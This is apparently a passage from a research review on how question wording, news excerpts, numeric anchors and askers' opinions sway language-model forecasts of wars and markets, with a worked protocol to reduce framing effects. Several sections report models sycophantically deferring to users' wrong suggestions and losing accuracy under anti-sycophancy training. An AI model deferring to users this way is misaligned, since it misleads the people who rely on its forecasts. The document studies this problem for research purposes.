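| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.5% | +2.3% | +5.9% | +15.5% | +12.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | +12.9% | +5.6% | +16.9% | +19.4% | +15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (later training data) | −10.4% | −8.2% | −9.6% | −9.4% | Not run |

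News alone made the first three models less accurate, by 2.4 to 4.0 points. But the full set of English material increased Gemini 2.5 Pro's error by 12 points, so most of the increase appeared only when the map, the chart and the traders' comments were added to the news. The chart by itself did not make that model less accurate. The differences in error were too small to establish firmly with 65 questions, and none remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

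### Why most upward moves were wrong

In the three models that did not know the outcomes, 64% to 72% of upward moves were wrong. Khandoga and colleagues use the wrong baseline for these questions when they compare this with 50%, which assumes that a forecaster without information would be wrong half the time.

Only 3 of the 65 territorial questions resolved "yes". Prices for the other 62 had to end at zero, so they must have fallen more than they rose. If prices fell in 70% of weeks, a model that raised its forecasts at random, without reading anything, would be wrong on 70% of those increases. The error rate should therefore be compared with how often prices fell. A better test would use a set of questions where about half resolve "yes", ideally including some about Ukrainian advances.

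The control model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, doesn't solve this problem. Its upward moves were wrong about as often as the other models', and because it already had information about what happened, the researchers conclude that the fault lies in the text. But the error rate should also be similar for every model if it comes from the mix of questions.

It's also unclear how much Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized about the outcomes. One question asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before June 2025. He had avoided suits since the 2022 invasion as a political statement. The other three models gave this a probability of 0.91 to 0.95, on the grounds that he would dress formally for a papal funeral. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better with 0.33, but a model that had memorized the outcome should have been close to 0.

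Falling prices may also explain why the models overestimated by 2.0 points before they were given any news. A forecaster who just repeats the current price will be too high whenever the price drops during the following week. With the price alone, the models' average lean was −0.3 points six hours ahead and +2.0 points seven days ahead, as we would expect if they stayed near the current price while it fell. The 2.0 points therefore need not reflect any belief about the Russian army.

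The further rise of 1.4 points is more convincing because the predictions with and without the English material were compared with the same later prices. The material did make the models expect more Russian success. It is less certain that they were wrong to do so, since all the questions come from one year of one war. The same articles might have seemed to improve the forecasts in a year when more towns fell.

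Market prices are an imperfect standard too. Khandoga and colleagues found that Polymarket prices overestimated Russian captures by 3.5 points, and inferred that the models' true error was probably larger than the one they measured. But two more captures among the 65 questions would have raised the share of "yes" outcomes by about 3 points and removed most of the market's apparent bias. Their test of this bias also treats several prices from the same market as independent evidence, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

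The models' written reasoning leaned in the same direction as their forecasts. In 444 samples, the researchers counted 60 phrases like "if Russia succeeds" and only 2 like "if Russia fails". They attribute the pattern to English-language coverage, but some of it could come from the questions, which named a Russian capture as the event to forecast. Naming an outcome may lead a forecaster to think of ways it could happen, as with the experts who judged the Cuban missile crisis.

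### Adding sources from one side

The Ukrainian material included about 47,000 posts from 16 Telegram channels, run mainly by soldiers, journalists and military analysts, along with articles from a defence news site and official daily loss figures. Adding it lowered the average overestimate from 3.4 points to 3.2. Accuracy on the territorial questions improved for all three models, but the improvement was not statistically significant. On diplomatic questions, the extra material raised the error of the two Gemini models by almost 6%.

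All 16 channels presented Ukrainian views. The researchers chose them to test the effect of adding sources that English-language collections leave out, and they don't describe the resulting mix as balanced. Text that plays down Russian prospects would lower forecasts of capture even if it contained no new facts, and on these questions lower forecasts were nearly always more accurate. A test that also added Russian channels could help separate the benefit of more information from the benefit of a slant that happened to favor the right answer. The new sources also changed the language of the prompt, which may affect forecasts by itself, as the experiments in Mandarin suggested.

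The models' predictions were no more accurate when they cited authoritative sources. The models cited the Institute for the Study of War in about half of their predictions, and correctly predicted the direction of the price in 50.9% of those cases, compared with 61.8% when they did not cite it. When they cited Ukraine's General Staff, they were right 41.5% of the time. The models may have cited these sources more often on hard questions, so the figures don't show that either source made their predictions worse.

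### Asking whether Russia will fail

Khandoga and colleagues also reversed the territorial questions, asking whether Russia would "fail to capture" a place rather than whether it would capture it. They converted the market prices in the prompt to match. Few other experiments have reworded forecasting questions about a real war, but the results take up only a few lines of an appendix and are hard to interpret.

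When models were given the full English material, some pairs of their answers contradicted each other. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, contradictions in one direction outnumbered those in the other by 47 to 1. The researchers call the more common type "original-down/anti-up" and conclude that English reporting is stronger evidence against Russian failure than for Russian capture.

The paper doesn't explain how the answers were coded, and the meaning of the ratio depends on that coding. If "anti-up" meant that the model raised the probability of failure, there would be no contradiction, because a lower chance of capture means a higher chance of failure. The label makes sense only if the second answer had already been converted into a probability of capture. On that reading, the model lowered the probability of whichever outcome the question named.

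For example, suppose the market price of a capture is 0.10, which converts to 0.90 for the reversed question. The model answers 0.07 to the original question and 0.85 to the reversed one. The second answer implies a 0.15 chance of capture, so the swing is (0.07 − 0.15) / 2 = −0.04. The negative swing means the model leans toward "no", the opposite of acquiescence.

If this reading is right, the result can be explained without the English articles. A model that tends to give any named event a low probability would produce the same pattern, and so might one that reacts to the loaded verb "fail". The ratio also leaves out how many pairs were consistent and how large the contradictions were, so it can't give an average change in the forecasts. It also comes from the model whose training data covered the outcomes, which makes its answers the least like true forecasts.

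The check does not rule out framing effects, although Khandoga and colleagues present it as evidence that question framing did not produce their main result. In at least one model, the contradictions between answers to a question and to its reverse were lopsided, which is itself a sign that framing affects the model's forecasts.

### When news turns a right answer into a wrong one

A smaller study, *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, covers more conflicts and subjects. Karkar and Chopra gave four models 150 prediction-market questions from the first seven months of 2025, with 25 in each of six categories. The models answered each question twice, once without news and once with up to ten news excerpts published before the question was created.

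On the 25 geopolitical questions, news did not make any model more accurate. GPT-5 got 84% right with and without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 each fell from 84% to 80%, or one question, and GPT-4.1 fell from 88% to 76%, or three questions. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. On the finance questions, all four models improved with news.

The study's Brier scores for geopolitics are hard to trust. GPT-4.1 scored 0.40 without news, although it got 88% of the answers right. If its probabilities had agreed with its yes/no answers, each right answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not have exceeded 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The models had to give their "confidence", but the prompt didn't specify whether that meant confidence in the answer given or in "yes", and their responses probably mix the two.

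Karkar and Chopra's individual cases are more informative about what can go wrong. One question asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, the model answered "no" with 0.85 confidence. After it read headlines from April and May about a likely rise to 150%, it answered "yes" with 0.65 confidence. The headlines described what might happen, but the question required the tariffs to be in force. A report that a ceasefire is close could cause the same mistake.

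In another case, the model gave too much weight to recent events. It gave a 0.34 chance that the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June, then raised this to 0.54 when given news of record highs. The index was not above 6,050 on that date. This example is weaker, because one outcome can't show that 0.54 was unreasonable, and a smaller shift that stayed below 0.50 would not have counted as an error.

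In the third case, a model was asked whether applications for MATS would open in March, and it first assumed correctly that MATS was an academic programme. The news search then returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model switched to forecasting that event. Conflict questions carry a similar risk whenever articles use a word such as "captured" more loosely than the resolution criteria do.

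These failures show that accurate news articles can be enough to mislead a model. The researchers picked out the examples, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

### Five models read the same articles

Models can also draw different conclusions from identical text. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, followed the first days of the war between Iran, the United States and Israel. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026 and wrote 42 questions about what would happen next. For each moment, they gave five models the news published up to then, from outlets including Al Jazeera, Reuters and Fox News. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787. They removed only duplicates and, when space ran out, the oldest articles.

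On 27 February, the day before the first strikes, the five models were asked whether the United States was likely to attack Iran directly. All five answered that strikes were imminent. But when asked separately whether the United States could prioritise sanctions or diplomacy over military action, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva and treated the military build-up as a bargaining tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave diplomacy a much lower probability, consistent with its first answer.

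The two questions are not exact opposites, since a government can negotiate and bomb in the same week. But the articles were the same for both, and the question about diplomacy seems to have led two of the models to the evidence about diplomacy. When the supplied news is long and contradictory, the wording of a question may therefore affect which articles a model relies on, an effect that short prompts don't reveal.

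The models also differed in which facts they treated as important. When missiles flew towards British bases in Cyprus, Gemini gave a high chance of Britain joining the war and cited calls for action from opposition politicians such as Nigel Farage. Claude and GPT-5.4 gave more weight to the government's decision to stay out of the first strikes and to the absence of British warships from the Gulf.

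Several of the study's questions contained a premise. One asked whether Iran's strikes would "remain symbolic", which assumes they were already symbolic. Another asked whether several countries could start ground operations "as the war escalates". Li and colleagues did not vary this wording, so its effect is unknown. Many questions also used "could" or "likely" without a deadline, and a model might reasonably read "could" as asking what was possible.

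The researchers scored each model as 1 minus the average distance between its forecasts and the outcomes. Scores averaged 0.79 on questions about the economic consequences and 0.67 on those about political signals or the spread of the war. These scores need caution because the measure rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.7 chance would expect to score 0.58 by answering 0.7 and 0.70 by answering 1. The researchers acknowledge that this may make assertive models look better.

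The study shows how models interpret news of a war, but not how much the news changed their forecasts, because no model answered the questions without the articles.

### Numbers in the prompt

Supplied text often contains a number that looks like an answer, such as a market price, a poll or a pundit's estimate. People tend to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

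Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 questions that asked for a quantity. None was a forecast about a conflict. On 60 of the questions, the model first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than a given figure, for example whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then gave its own estimate. The researchers compared the estimates after a high figure and after a low one:

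anchoring index = |median after high figure − median after low figure| / |high figure − low figure|

An index of 0 means that the figure in the question made no difference, and 1 means that the estimates moved as far as the figure did. In studies of people, the index is usually between 0.4 and 0.6. If a model put the chance of a ceasefire at 36% after "Is it higher or lower than 60%?" and at 20% after "Is it higher or lower than 20%?", the index would be 16 / 40 = 0.4.

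The other 40 questions each came after an irrelevant sentence with a number in it. For example, a sentence about a slot machine stopping on 114 came before a question about the weight of a pelican. Across both types, models were clearly affected on between 22% of questions (Qwen3 in its reasoning mode) and about 61% (a very small model). Irrelevant numbers affected the larger models much less than the "higher or lower" questions did. Qwen3's answers clearly changed on 5% of the questions with irrelevant numbers, and GPT-4o's on about 13%.

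Both measures ignore direction, so a model whose forecast moved away from the number would also count as anchored. Some of the effect of the irrelevant sentences may simply be distraction.

When Huang and colleagues told two small models to think carefully before answering, the share of affected questions rose slightly in both. Asking the models to set a standard for their reasoning before answering cut the share from 35% to 25% in Llama 3.1 8B but made no real difference in Qwen 2.5 7B.

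How easily a model is anchored seems to depend more on its confidence than on its knowledge. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and followed them when they were unsure, whether or not they were right. Those experiments concerned numerical estimates, not wars. If the result also holds for forecasts about contested conflicts, models should be easy to anchor there because they have little reason to be confident.

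A number from a good source should move the forecast, though. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), adding the market price to the prompt improved a forecasting system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its forecasts moved closer to the outcomes by an average of 0.017 on a set of questions, half of which had no market price. Four other systems that received the price did no better on the market questions than simply repeating it would have, and one did slightly worse. Murphy's own system beat the price in the paper's first version, but a revised analysis with a different scoring formula found a smaller lead that could be due to chance.

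How much weight a model should give the market price depends on the market. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined a system's forecasts with market prices to find which mixture came closest to the outcomes. On questions from ForecastBench, the price added nothing to the system's own forecast. On a set of busier markets, where prices were more accurate than the system, the best mixture gave about a third of the weight to the system and about two thirds to the price. With those weights, a model that would say 0.20 on its own should make a large shift, to about 0.33, when its prompt includes a price of 0.40.

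A shift towards a number is not enough to show anchoring, just as a shift towards an expert's opinion is not enough to show sycophancy. An experiment could present the same number to some copies of a model as the price on a busy market and to others as the result of a dice roll. The dice roll is irrelevant to the forecast, so any shift towards it would be pure anchoring. A similar test for articles would keep the facts of a battle the same and change only the verbs and the order of events. Neither Khandoga and colleagues nor Li and colleagues ran such a test, because they used real news, in which the facts and the slant changed together.

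## Ways of asking that reduce the effect of framing

Researchers have tested several remedies for framing. Some checked whether forecasts for related events were consistent with each other, some measured accuracy, and others counted how often a model gave in to a user. A remedy can improve one of these measures and worsen another. None of the studies put a loaded premise into a question about a war. The forecasting studies cover many subjects and report no separate results for geopolitics, and most of the others used factual questions.

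### Reconciling related forecasts

The most thorough test on forecasts is *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, by Yuan, Alur and colleagues. They started with a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 that could search for news from before each question's release but could not open prediction markets. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions, including the opposite question, a series of events in which each implies the next (winning by 5% of the vote implies winning by 1%) and, where possible, a set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. The forecaster answered every question separately and gave its reasons.

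A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read the whole group, including the reasons, and revised each forecast. Yuan and colleagues had trained this "reconciler" on earlier questions from ForecastBench, giving roughly equal weight to a low Brier score, forecasts consistent with each other, and small changes to the original forecasts. The test used 1,587 newer questions, 243 from prediction platforms and 1,344 from datasets such as economic statistics. The two types of question counted equally.

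The error is (d + o − 1)², where d is the direct forecast and o is the forecast for the opposite question. The unaided forecaster's average error was 0.047, so d + o typically differed from 1 by about 0.22 (the square root of 0.047), and the swing was half that, 0.11. The reconciler cut the error to 0.005, a swing of about 0.04. Before reconciliation, the typical swing was 0.14 on the platform questions and 0.06 on the dataset questions. Questions about invasions and peace talks are probably more like the platform questions.

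The table compares the reconciler with simpler methods and with versions that lacked one component. All figures are changes from the unaided forecaster, so negative figures are improvements. The last column pools the results for opposite questions and for larger sets of outcomes.

| Method | Brier score | Error on opposite questions | Error on all sets that should add up to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
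| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −89% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −76% | −42% |
| Smallest arithmetic change that makes forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, given the rules but no reasons | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, given the reasons | −5.8% | −22% | −18% |
| Reconciler without the reasons | −2.7% | −85% | −82% |
| Reconciler without a reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −52% |
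| Reconciler shown ten runs of one question, no related questions | −8.9% | −72% | −58% |

More consistent forecasts are not necessarily more accurate. When the prompt listed the consistency rules, GPT-5.1's forecasts followed them perfectly but became less accurate. Adjusting forecasts arithmetically also makes them perfectly consistent, but it doesn't show which of two conflicting forecasts rests on better evidence.

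The reconciler's gain in accuracy seems to have little to do with consistency. It was just as accurate without the reward for consistency, and almost as accurate when it saw only repeated attempts at the same question. Removing the reasons eliminated most of the gain, which probably came from training a model to judge another model's reasoning. The reconciler was far more consistent than a plain average of ten runs, but its advantage in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

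### How much of the swing is noise

Averaging ten runs reduced the error on opposite questions by 76%, although no run took the opposite question into account. Averaging ten runs divides random variance by ten but leaves a stable effect of the wording unchanged, so we can estimate both parts from the two published figures:

stable part + random part = 0.0468

stable part + random part / 10 = 0.0112

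The random part comes to 0.0396 and the stable part to 0.0072, so about 85% of the squared error was noise, and the lasting swing was closer to 0.04 than to 0.11. This assumes the runs were independent. Kotawala found a larger lasting swing, 0.09 to 0.10, in Claude Haiku 4.5, so the result for GPT-5.1 may not hold for other models.

GPT-5.1 was also less accurate on the opposite questions, with a Brier score of 0.176 against 0.152 for the originals. The square rule gives the score that a midpoint of one direct and one opposite forecast would have earned:

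(0.1517 + 0.1765) / 2 − 0.1082² = 0.152

That is no better than the direct forecast alone. ArbitrageForecaster had a similar problem with GPT-4o-mini. Spending the money on a second run of the original question would have done more for accuracy, since the improvement from averaging ten runs implies that the average of two would score about 0.146. The opposite question is worth asking because it shows how much the answer depends on the outcome named.

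### Prompts that aim at accuracy

Many people try to improve a forecast by adding advice to the prompt. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 such additions against a one-sentence request for a probability. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024, one of which was whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea by the end of the year.

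In the main analysis, no addition to the prompt made the forecasts significantly more accurate, and two made them significantly worse. Asking for Bayesian reasoning raised the Brier score by 0.030, and asking the model to propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one raised it by 0.033. The Bayesian prompt also produced more extreme forecasts, averaging 20 points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request.

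A simpler analysis found small gains of 0.015 to 0.019 from three prompts, two of which asked how often similar events had happened. Schoenegger and colleagues then combined the more promising prompts, added some from earlier research, and included the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Again, none of the prompts was reliably better. One that asked the model to think of related statements, give new odds assuming each was true, and then settle on a final figure was worse by 0.023.

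The study could easily have missed a small benefit. With about 390 comparisons per prompt and differences that typically varied by 0.11, it could reliably detect only improvements of about 0.016 or more, and the reconciler's total improvement was 0.014.

Metaculus used a program to search for better prompts. The program wrote 25, tested them on 112 open questions, and kept changing and combining the best until it had tried 100. It scored forecasts against the site's community forecast, on a scale where answering 50% every time earns 0 and matching the community earned 38.8. On 230 new questions, the best prompt raised GPT-4.1's score from 15.0 to 21.5 and the small GPT-4.1-nano's from −6.4 to 11.7. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20.3 with the original prompt and no more than 18.1 with the new ones. The prompts tuned for GPT-4.1 also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's scores, so a prompt that helps one model needs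 to be tested again before it is used with another.

Both studies asked each question in only one form, so they can't show whether any prompt makes forecasts more consistent across wordings. The Metaculus prompt includes a line that looks useful for this, reminding the model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. If A and B are at war, the status quo is that they have not signed an agreement, whether the question asks if they will sign or if they will fail to sign. The reminder should therefore pull both versions of the question towards the same forecast, but nobody has tested this.

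### Telling the model not to agree

The most obvious way to reduce the influence of an asker's stated belief is to instruct the model not to be sycophantic. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested two such instructions on factual questions. Without them, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to the user's doubts or wrong suggestions 57% of the time. One instruction lowered this to 22% and the other to 43%. They had less effect on Qwen 2.5 7B, lowering its rate from 51% to 48% and 44%, respectively.

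The instructions also had little effect when users gave reasons, as people asking about wars often do. When the user argued for a wrong answer, Llama agreed 90% of the time without an instruction and 79% of the time with the stronger instruction.

With the stronger instruction, Llama's score on MMLU, a general exam, fell from 57% to 36%, and its score on a trivia test fell from 62% to 37%. In the four frontier models in the study, the more an instruction reduced deference to the user, the more it also reduced updating on reliable sources (a correlation of 0.87). A forecaster that ignores a reliable report of a signed agreement is worse than one that defers to the user.

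### Rewriting the message as a question

Dubois and colleagues found that models were much less sycophantic when people asked a question than when they stated a view. They turned this into a remedy by having a model rewrite the statement as a question before answering. In one version, the same model rewrote the message and answered it in a single conversation. In the other, a separate model rewrote the message, and the answering model saw only the question.

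On the study's statistical scale, where only differences between scores matter, sycophancy was 1.13 with no intervention and 0.51 with an instruction not to be sycophantic. Rewriting the prompt in the same conversation lowered the score to 0.16, and having a separate model rewrite it lowered the score to −0.55. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" reduced sycophancy much less than the instruction did.

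The advantage of a separate rewriter makes sense because the answering model never receives the asker's opinion. But the replies were advice, not forecasts, so it is a guess that the method would also make probabilities less sensitive to framing.

Rewriting a question does not remove every premise. "A's offensive has collapsed, so I'm sure they will settle" could become "Will they settle now that A's offensive has collapsed?", which drops the asker's certainty but still assumes the collapse. A rewriter could also remove real evidence, such as a report the asker has read, along with the opinion. It needs instructions to drop opinions and keep facts that have a source.

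### Checking the premises

Presupposition checkers are meant to catch claims that remain after a question is rewritten. Most list what the question takes for granted, check each claim, and then answer or object. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested such methods on four sets of factual questions. In almost every setting, the methods that caught more false premises also did worse on ordinary questions, because they wrongly corrected true premises.

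The fact-checking was the weak point because it rejected many true premises. On simple questions about facts from Wikidata, a public database, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94% of false premises but accepted only 76% of true ones. On questions about cancer, it accepted only 31% of true premises. Letting it reason first usually made it reject even more true premises.

Wang and colleagues also read 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found a false premise in about 13. If a checker with Gemini's success rates on the Wikidata questions examined 100 questions like these, with one premise each, it would correctly object to about 12 and wrongly to about 21, so nearly two thirds of its objections would be mistaken. When the researchers weighted their results by the 13% rate, answering the question directly was the best method.

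The problem could be worse for forecasts, because the checkers tended to reject claims they could not verify, and nobody can yet verify a claim about next spring. If a question mentions "the coming offensive", a checker that must label the assumption that an offensive is coming as true or false would probably label it false. Asking for the probability of an offensive avoids that choice, and the forecast can then take that probability into account.

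### Training for the same answer across wordings

Developers can also train a model to ignore the asker's view. The 2023 paper *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* did this with artificial examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true. The method worked best when examples with claims the model could not judge were removed.

In consistency training, a more recent method, the model first answers a plain question. Developers then train it to give the same answer when the prompt also contains a cue, such as a user's preference for option A. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied this to Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Google models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They tested one version that trained each model to match its written output on the plain question, and another that trained it to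 match its internal activity. Both reduced how often the models chose a wrong answer that the user had suggested, with little or no loss on MMLU.

*Position* (2026) treats sycophancy and inconsistency between paraphrases as the same kind of failure, since in both cases the answer changes although the task does not. This idea extends easily to forecasting, where training could reward a model for giving two paraphrases the same probability, and for giving a question and its opposite probabilities that add up to 1. The closest existing example is the reconciler of Yuan and colleagues, though it is trained to adjust forecasts after they are made and does not change the original forecaster.

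Cues are sometimes correct, however. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of consistency training on two small models. All four reduced the influence of wrong cues, but they reduced the influence of correct cues about as much, so the models had not learned when to follow a cue.

The position of the cue also mattered. The cue always came before the question in training. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful effect in both models. A model trained this way might ignore "I'm sure they'll settle" at the start of a message but still follow it at the end.

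Similarly, training a model to resist pushback from users can make it less likely to correct its mistakes. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to keep a correct answer when the user objected without evidence. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 33 percentage points less often on a set of fact-checking questions, but it also became 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer after reading a reference note with the relevant facts. Training for both goals at once improved both in only 9 of 16 model-dataset combinations.

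In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained five models with separate rewards for resisting pressure, staying faithful to supplied context, keeping a consistent position, not simply agreeing, and being correct. Sycophancy fell in all five, by up to 17 points on a kind of pressure not included in the training. Separate rewards seem a sensible way to keep models willing to update when they should, though these results do not concern forecasts.

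Rewarding consistency alone also risks strengthening sycophancy, which the methods tested in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) consistently amplified. The researchers attribute this to selecting for stable answers when sycophancy was already a stable habit.

### A protocol for one question

No single remedy deals with every premise, but several work on different parts of a question. The table lists them in an order that readers can follow with any model, though nobody has tested the whole sequence.

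| Step | What it removes | What it leaves | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Fix the event, deadline and resolution criteria | Accidental changes of event, and loaded verbs such as "collapse" | The outcome that the question names | Reasoned only |
| 2. Remove the asker's view | Stated beliefs and hopes | Presuppositions, and any slant in supplied text | Tested on advice, not forecasts |
| 3. Turn premises into conditions | Presuppositions | Errors in the conditional forecasts | Reasoned only; models have forecast poorly under conditions |
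| 4. Ask for the event and its opposite in separate sessions | No premise, but it exposes the effect of naming one outcome | Anything that both questions contain | Tested on general forecasts |
| 5. Repeat both questions | Random variation, but no premise | Every premise still in the questions | Tested on general forecasts |
| 6. Combine the answers | Much of the lean towards or away from the named outcome | Anything that both questions contain | Tested on general forecasts, with mixed effects on accuracy |
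| 7. Report the swing | No premise, but readers can see how much the wording mattered | Uncertainty about the war itself | Reasoned only |

None of the seven steps corrects for one-sided articles. Both questions should at least come with the same text. Adding sources from another side may help, although the benefit was small and uncertain in the test on the war in Ukraine.

### The protocol with numbers

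This section uses the message from the start of the report as its example: "With A's army falling apart I can't see this lasting, so how likely is a ceasefire by June?" The forecasts below are invented.

The plain question is "What is the probability that A and B will sign a ceasefire by 30 June 2027?" The full resolution criteria follow it and define "a ceasefire by June" before anyone sees the forecast.

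The question should leave out opinions such as "I can't see this lasting". It can include a report of mass surrenders that the asker has read, with its source and date, but should probably present it as a reference rather than as the asker's own claim. Ma and colleagues found that models corrected their wrong answers 7 to 15 points less often when a note began "I think" than when the same note began "Here is a reference note".

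"A's army is falling apart" is too vague to be a condition. A version that someone could check is "A loses control of its eastern regional capital by 31 March". Suppose the model gives this a probability of 0.30. In further sessions, it gives a ceasefire a probability of 0.50 if the city falls and 0.20 if it does not. The overall forecast is then:

0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.29

A model that assumed the collapse would happen might have answered 0.50. Because models have used conditions poorly, it seems safer to treat 0.29 as a check and take the main forecast from the plain question.

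The opposite question is "What is the probability that A and B will not have signed a ceasefire by 30 June 2027?" It uses the same criteria, and any market price in the prompt is converted to the price for no ceasefire. Each run needs a new session with no memory of earlier runs.

The number of runs depends on how much the answers vary and how small an effect the asker wants to detect. Suppose single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the aim is to detect a difference of 5 points between the direct forecast and the one implied by the opposite question. For each wording this takes:

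2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.08² / 0.05² ≈ 40 runs

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. A difference of 5 points is a swing of only 2.5 points. Seven runs per wording are enough to detect a difference of 12 points.

Real forecasters may need more runs. The noise estimated above for GPT-5.1 is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.14, so detecting a 5-point difference would take more than 120 runs per wording. Someone who only wants a better forecast can stop much sooner, since ten runs improved the Brier score by 6.6%.

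Suppose 40 runs of each question give average probabilities of 0.34 for a ceasefire and 0.78 for no ceasefire. The second figure implies 0.22 for a ceasefire. In log-odds, 0.34 is −0.663 and 0.22 is −1.266, and their average is −0.964, which converts back to a probability of about 0.28. The ordinary midpoint is also 0.28.

The swing is (0.34 − 0.22) / 2 = 0.06, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.02 from random variation. A useful report would read, "The forecast is a 28% chance of a ceasefire. The model gave 34% when asked about a ceasefire, and its answer when asked about no ceasefire implied 22%." The range from 22% to 34% reflects only one change of wording, so it does not cover all reasonable forecasts. A well-informed analyst might defend 10% or 50%.

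A small swing would not prove that steps 2 and 3 had worked, because an asker's confidence can move both answers together. A direct test is to run the whole protocol twice, once starting from an optimist's message and once from a pessimist's message about the same war. Combined forecasts of 0.28 and 0.29 would mean that the askers' views had little effect, whereas 0.36 and 0.21 would mean that the rewriting had not removed all of their influence.

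### Checking accuracy as well

A model that answers 50% to every question would pass all these tests, but its Brier score would be 0.25, far worse than the 0.152 of the unaided GPT-5.1 forecaster.

In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, one version of Gemma seemed unusually resistant to wrong suggestions, but it answered "D" to 54% of questions even without a suggestion. A model biased towards one option will often choose it whether the suggestion is right or wrong. Once the researchers adjusted for this bias, much of the model's apparent advantage disappeared.

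Anyone who adopts the protocol should therefore score its forecasts on resolved questions and compare the scores with those of the model's ordinary forecasts and a simple base rate. Reliably detecting an improvement of 0.01 in Brier score takes about 950 questions if the difference in score between two methods typically varies by 0.11 from question to question, as it did for many of the prompts that Schoenegger and colleagues tested. The largest test on the war in Ukraine had only 111 questions, collected over a year.
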